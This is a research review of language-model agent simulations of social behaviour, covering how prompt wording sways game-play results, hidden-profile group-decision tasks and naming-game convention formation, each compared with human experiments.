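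The difference matters most in new situations. People can trust a predictive model in situations like those where researchers have tested it. But a government studying the effect of an untried policy has no past outcomes to check predictions against, and Zhao and colleagues argue that it then needs a plausible mechanism. Wu and colleagues add that predictions of past events are weak evidence even when the prompt omits names and dates, since a model may guess the event and recall the outcome from its training.

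The 1,000-person study supports using agents to predict how similar Americans would answer similar questions, but it does not show why the agents answer as they do.

### How much does the wording matter?

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether results hold up under changes that should not matter. Its first case was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

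The agents played 10 rounds. All had instructions to be strategic and maximize their own payoff, but the researchers wrote the description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, those with the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with the paragraph. A researcher who used only one of these two formats might have concluded that cooperation emerges easily or that it doesn't, depending on the format.

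The size of this gap depended on the model.

| Model | Largest gap in cooperation between formats |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1 point |

Ye and colleagues call this a butterfly effect, in which small differences grow as agents interact, but in their own data the format reversed GPT-5.2 agents' choices even without feedback between players. Against an opponent that always cooperated, agents with the table earned 2 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. An agent facing that opponent gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so the agents with the table must have defected in nearly every round and the agents with the paragraph must have cooperated in nearly every round.

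In a second case, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted in a simulated social network. Starting with slightly more links between like-minded agents raised the share of interactions within the same camp from 46% to 54%. Showing each agent 10 posts instead of 5 raised it from 54% to 57%. The length of the agents' memory made no significant difference. Ye and colleagues accept the effect of the starting network because who is linked to whom should matter in real networks too.

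They call for robustness audits, in which researchers vary such choices and report which findings survive. Audits should be stricter for causal claims than for exploratory studies, and strictest for policy advice. Auditing every choice would be too expensive, so they suggest concentrating on those most likely to affect the claim.

In Wu and colleagues' review, 20 of the 21 studies varied at least something, though nine of those 20 did so only partially. Larooij and Törnberg wrote that none of the 35 papers they reviewed had done the necessary sensitivity analysis and that most relied on a single run. The two reviews cover different sets of papers and apply different standards.

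An audit cannot show that a simulation is accurate. The format hardly affected DeepSeek-V3.2, but the model could still cooperate much more or less often than people do.

### What defenders consider sound uses

Supporters of these simulations accept many of the criticisms. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers can already use language-model simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, and may soon be able to use them more widely. Errors in a simulated pilot do limited damage because the real experiment then uses human participants.

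Their evidence includes the 1,000-person study and a test in which GPT-4, with simple prompts, predicted 91% of the variation in the average effects of experiments, after an adjustment for measurement error. They note that most studies have used only a few of the ways to improve accuracy, such as richer background information or further training on social science data. Low accuracy in an early study may therefore reflect its prompts more than the approach. But these results concern individual answers and average effects, so they do little to answer the criticism about interaction.

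Joon Sung Park, who led the Smallville and 1,000-person studies, told Stanford HAI that such agents will "power a lot of future policymaking and science." But his team's policy brief, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, says that current designs still need work before they can be used reliably.

Taillandier and colleagues consider language-model agents most valuable in games and training exercises, where the goal is a convincing character. They find it defensible to use the agents to explore ideas if the patterns hold across different random seeds, wordings and models. To study causes, they would let language models make only certain decisions inside a conventional agent-based model with explicit rules. They see no support yet for using the agents to make precise forecasts, such as predicting election results.

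The simulation of the AI industry by Dave and colleagues comes close to following this advice. Language models play organizations such as AI developers, funders and a regulator, while 51 groups of consumers follow fixed rules. The researchers can replace the language models with rules to see which results depend on the models. When they made benchmark questions private, the gap between scores and user satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but widened on a few. They present this result as a hypothesis for others to test with real data.

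ABSClaw, a system by He and colleagues, is designed to make the simulated world itself more realistic. It takes its agents' traits from surveys and censuses, its places from map data and its social ties from real networks. A program then assembles the simulation from 26 standard operations, so that two simulations of the same process differ less in their code. In three case studies, each kind of real data brought the results closer to what actually happened. But the system's main benchmark of 193 tasks scores whether the simulation runs and follows its description, and has a language model rate how plausible the results are, which is the final check for most tasks.

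## Agent groups in experiments first run on people

The study of 1,052 Americans compared people with agents one at a time. Two classic experiments allow a comparison of whole groups, because social scientists ran them on people and researchers much later ran them on language models. In the hidden profile task, a group has to pool facts that its members hold separately, and groups of people and groups of agents both tend to fail. In the naming game, pairs of players try to choose the same name, and both kinds of group can settle on one name without a leader. The outcomes look alike, but the causes probably differ, because agents that are copies of one model often start with the same preferences and may have been trained on accounts of the published experiments.

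### A choice that depends on private facts

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara must choose between two sites for a clinic, and every point in favor of a site counts equally.

| Member | Points for North | Points for South | Preference before the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Low rent, bus stop, parking | Near the hospital, large waiting room, bright rooms, low taxes | South, 4 to 3 |
| Ben | Low rent, elevator, room to expand | The same four | South, 4 to 3 |
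| Cara | Low rent, quiet street, new wiring | The same four | South, 4 to 3 |

Together the three members know seven points for North and four for South, so North is the better site, but all three arrive preferring South. This is called a hidden profile, because nobody can see the better option until the members share what each of them alone knows.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, predicted that discussion would often fail to solve the problem. One reason is that a fact known to everyone has more chances to come up. If each member mentions any given point with a probability of 0.3, a point known to all three comes up with a probability of 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66, and a private one with a probability of 0.3. On average, the discussion would include

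South: 4 × 0.66 = 2.6 points

North: 0.66 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.5 points

Each member would hear about 1.2 new points for North, bringing their count to 4.2 for North against 4 for South. A fair-minded committee would still be almost evenly split. People also tend to bring up points for the option they already prefer, which pushes the discussion toward South.

### How human groups did

Stasser and Titus had students read descriptions of three invented candidates for student body president, hand the descriptions back and meet in groups of four. Candidate A had eight good qualities and the others had four each. When every member had read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. When the researchers divided A's good qualities among the members, only 18% of 38 groups did.

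Discussion did not correct the mistake. In the groups whose facts were arranged to favor candidate B, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after it, although the researchers had warned the students that others might have information they lacked. Seven groups with divided facts chose A, and each included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

Later experiments found the same pattern. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups talked much more about facts all members knew than about private ones, and were less likely to find the right answer when facts were divided among members. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on the facts all members knew, but only how much private information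 they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turns the hidden profile into HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. One knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but together they do.

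Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks and adapted five from experiments with people. GPT-4.1 wrote the other 57. The researchers kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when the facts were divided among them. The score is the share of agents that choose the right option.

Across 15 models, groups whose members each had only some of the facts scored 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts scored 80.7%. Guessing among the three options would score 33%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1% in groups and 98.1% as a single agent with all the facts. Stronger reasoning did not reliably help, as the GPT-5 models did not do much better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

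The researchers also ran three of the tasks with 24 groups of four people recruited online. The groups had 15 minutes to chat. Each person earned $1 for a correct answer and another $1 if the whole group was correct.

| | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Facts divided, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Facts divided, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

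Both kinds of group improved by talking, and both stayed well below the level that individuals reached with all the facts. People made up 54% of that gap:

(38.5 − 12.5) ÷ (60.4 − 12.5) = 0.54

The agents made up 31%. The exact difference is uncertain because there were only three tasks, but the agents had more to gain from discussion and gained less.

### Why people and agents fail to share

People have several reasons to leave facts out. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, mention information overload and a tendency to remember facts that favor the option a person already prefers. Stasser and Titus add a social expectation that people will argue for their own choice. Forgetting can't explain the agents' failure, because their facts stay in the prompt throughout the discussion.

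Li and colleagues tested whether the agents had trouble sharing facts or using them. On 18 tasks, a program added everything an agent knew to its first message. GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. People scored only 60.4% when given every fact, so part of their difficulty was weighing the evidence.

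The size of these gains is less certain because the starting scores were unusually low. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the whole benchmark, three times its score on the 18 tasks. GPT-4.1 scored 32.1% on the 58 tasks for four agents. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. The same uncertainty applies to their proposed remedy, which raised three models to between 73% and 80% on the same 18 tasks. In this procedure, each agent states one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option may be wrong, then sums up before voting.

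The instructions may also have discouraged sharing, because agents had to keep each message to one or two sentences and nobody told them that their facts differed from the others'. Telling GPT-4.1 agents about the difference raised their score on three tasks from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Asking them to be cooperative or to reason step by step made almost no difference.

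Another likely cause is that the agents were copies of one model. Before discussion, 12.5% of people already favored the right option, compared with 0.8% of GPT-4.1 agents. If members judge independently, the chance that a group of four includes at least one such person is

1 − 0.875⁴ = 41%

For the agents it is 3%, so a human group is much more likely to contain someone who will argue for the right answer. Weaker models also agreed quickly, with messages such as "I agree—let's choose East Town", like the overly agreeable residents of Smallville.

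Li and colleagues prompted some agents to take an adversarial stance to add disagreement. One such agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Discussion improved scores by 34.8 points in groups of three and by only 0.6 points in groups of seven, although the larger groups also worked on different tasks.

Memorization of the original experiments is a less plausible explanation for the failures, because a model that recognized a hidden profile would probably also know that the remedy is to share private facts.

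### The naming game with people

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, paired online participants at random and showed them a picture of a face. Both players typed a name for the face at the same time. Each earned $0.50 if the names matched and lost $0.25 if they didn't. They saw each other's choice and then played with someone else. Nobody knew how many people were playing, and nobody earned anything for agreement across the whole group.

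A model from physics explains how agreement can spread anyway. Suppose Ana says "Mia" to Ben, who has never heard the name and adds it to those he might try. Ben later says "Mia" to Cara, who already knows it. They match, so both drop their other names. Each match removes competing names, and a name that gets slightly ahead tends to win.

When players in groups of 24 could meet anyone in their group, more than 60% used the same name by round 12, and everyone did by rounds 20 to 22. Groups of 48 and one group of 96 also agreed on a name. In other games, each player had only four possible partners. Those players matched more often at first, but they formed local groups that used different names. After 25 rounds, only about a third of the players used the most popular name, and none of these games produced a common name.

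### The naming game with language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) replaced the people with copies of a language model. Each agent chose one of ten letters, listed in a new random order every time, and its prompt included its last five games. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, the same two-to-one ratio as in the human game.

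Populations of 24 agents agreed on a letter by about round 15 with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and more slowly with the older Llama 2. Populations of up to 200 also agreed. The human groups took 20 to 22 rounds, but the human and agent studies may count rounds differently. A follow-up to the agent study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), defines a round as a number of interactions equal to the number of agents. Each interaction involves two agents, so an agent plays two games per round on average. If the first agent study counted the same way, 15 rounds are about 30 games per agent, more than the people needed.

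The agents could also meet anyone in the population, so the study tested only the arrangement in which people succeeded. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) extends the game to other networks, using stored probabilities from four models instead of live agents.

### Collective bias

All ten letters earn the same reward, so each should win equally often. In the agent populations, some letters won much more often than others, and the favorites depended on the model. This happened even when single agents had no clear preference, an effect Flint Ashery and colleagues call collective bias.

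A simplified game with only the letters Q and M shows how the bias arises. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose Q 49.2% of the time and M 50.8%. After one game, it nearly always copied its partner, repeating its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switching 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. If agents always copied, two mismatched agents would swap letters and the number favoring each letter would never change, so the population can agree only because agents sometimes don't copy.

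Llama 3.1's departures favored M. After an agent played M against Q and then Q against M, failing both times, it chose M 84.8% of the time. With the letters reversed in its memory, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. By the third game, agents chose M 56.3% of the time overall. Each additional M made the next partner more likely to see one, so a small asymmetry in how the model responded to its history grew into a population-wide preference for M.

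Flint and colleagues found that outcomes depend less on chance in larger populations. They simulated up to thousands of agents by storing the model's choice probabilities for every possible memory. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 62.6% to 100% as the population grew. The favored word can also differ between models. Given "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

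This predictability weakens the comparison with human conventions, which are usually thought to be arbitrary in the sense that a country could have chosen to drive on the other side of the road. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that a regularity does not count as a norm when repeated runs can no longer produce different outcomes. No one yet knows whether people show a similar collective bias, and Flint Ashery and colleagues call for tests on people.

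### Overturning a convention

Centola (2018), in *Tipping Point Supplementary Materials*, describes a human naming game in which planted participants kept entering an alternative name until the game ended. The other players adopted that name once the planted participants made up about 21% to 25% of the group.

Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated this with agents that always played the losing letter. The share needed to convert the others ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent among 48) to 67%, a majority, with Llama 2. The share also depended on the letter, because a favored one was harder to displace. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. The human figure falls inside this range, but the range is so wide that this is little evidence of a match.

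*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* tested 12 small open models with SILICA, a set of five games with published human results. Seven models had a measurable tipping point, and none fell in the human range of 21% to 25%. Two tipped at 20%, which is hard to distinguish from the human result because one agent is 4% of a population of 24. The other five needed 30% or more, clearly above the human range.

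### Did the agents already know the experiment?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may only repeat what they read in training. They showed 14 models the rules of the naming game and asked what the setup resembled. Most models recognized a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. Fewer predicted that the players would converge. The models had presumably read about such games, so they would behave the same way whether they worked out a convention or repeated what they had read. Barrie and Törnberg note that experiments on people can have a similar problem, since economics students reach the textbook outcome in coordination games more often than others.

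The original researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). When they asked the models whether they faced one opponent or a population, the models always answered one opponent. An agent that followed its own advice and stuck to its first successful letter would hinder wider agreement, because different pairs start with different letters. An agent reciting a known ending would also ignore a committed minority, but the agents switched in response to one.

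This is good evidence that the agents respond to their recent games and do not just act out a known result. It does not rule out that they learned how to respond from text about such games, and it does not address shared preferences. Collective bias may even be a sign of shared preferences, because every agent has the same quirk.

SILICA shows how shared preferences can be mistaken for a social process. Six of its models formed a convention within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could detect one. In the five of these with complete records, the agents matched in every one of the first 20 interactions, choosing the first name on the list before they had any experience to learn from. All agents saw the same list in the same order. Centola and Baronchelli removed this cue in a control experiment with people, and Flint Ashery and colleagues also removed it.

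When each agent got the names in its own random order, the five models took 75 to 129 interactions to agree but still chose the same name in every run, so they shared a preference for the name itself rather than its position on the list. The agents did negotiate to some extent once the order differed, so both explanations are partly right.

Changing the payoffs can test whether agents follow the incentives or repeat a familiar pattern. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often refuse offers below about a third of the points. SILICA changed the rules so that rejecting gave the responder 40 points, which means a responder earns more by refusing any lower offer. Of the 12 models, only the one trained to reason set its cutoff at 40. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to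 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its cutoff was close to the usual human one, even though refusing would have earned it more. Qwen3-8B accepted all 540 offers, including those of 10 points.

Qwen3-32B also seemed to follow a familiar pattern of play in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs made cooperation the better choice in every round. It always cooperated in the first nine rounds, then defected 32% of the time in the tenth, as players often do in the standard game. These models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so larger ones may respond better to incentives.

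### What the agents have at stake

Participants in the human naming game could gain or lose real money, while the agents' points were numbers in a prompt. Flint Ashery and colleagues report that agents often treated their partner as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to reduce the partner's score. *In Search of Machine Normativity* concludes that the game shows models can maintain a norm when given a stake, but does not show which norms they would form from stakes of their own.

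SILICA found that conventions still formed when the rules rewarded agents for choosing different names. This suggests that the agents agree partly out of habit, because people given the same incentive would have a reason to avoid a common name. SILICA instead treats the result as evidence that convention formation is a robust finding.

Reputation matters less to the naming game comparison because the human players were anonymous and did not know whom they faced in a given round. It could matter more in the hidden profile task, where students argued for their candidate face to face. Agents also don't get tired, although 30 short rounds probably did not exhaust many people.

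### Changing the wording and mixing the models

Flint Ashery and colleagues rewrote their prompt as bullet points and as a narrative, and replaced the letters with random six-character strings. Populations still agreed, and some strings still won more often than others. The researchers also tested a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning. It developed a bias by the second game, so a bias can arise without that training. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites a study in which rewording changed the numerical results but left the collective pattern similar.

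Smaller models were less stable. In SILICA, showing the agents' persona as a table instead of a sentence reduced the share of Phi-3 runs that formed a convention from 90% to zero. Llama 3.1 8B went from never forming a convention to always forming one with a self-interested persona.

The naming game studies by Flint Ashery and colleagues and by Flint and colleagues used only one model per population. Li and colleagues call some of their groups heterogeneous, but the agents differed only in how adversarial their prompts were. Mixing models would test the effect of shared training more directly. Half a population could run on a model that favors "her" and half on one that favors "his", so that agents could not agree just because they had the same preference. In a hidden profile, a mixed group would be more likely to start with members who disagree.
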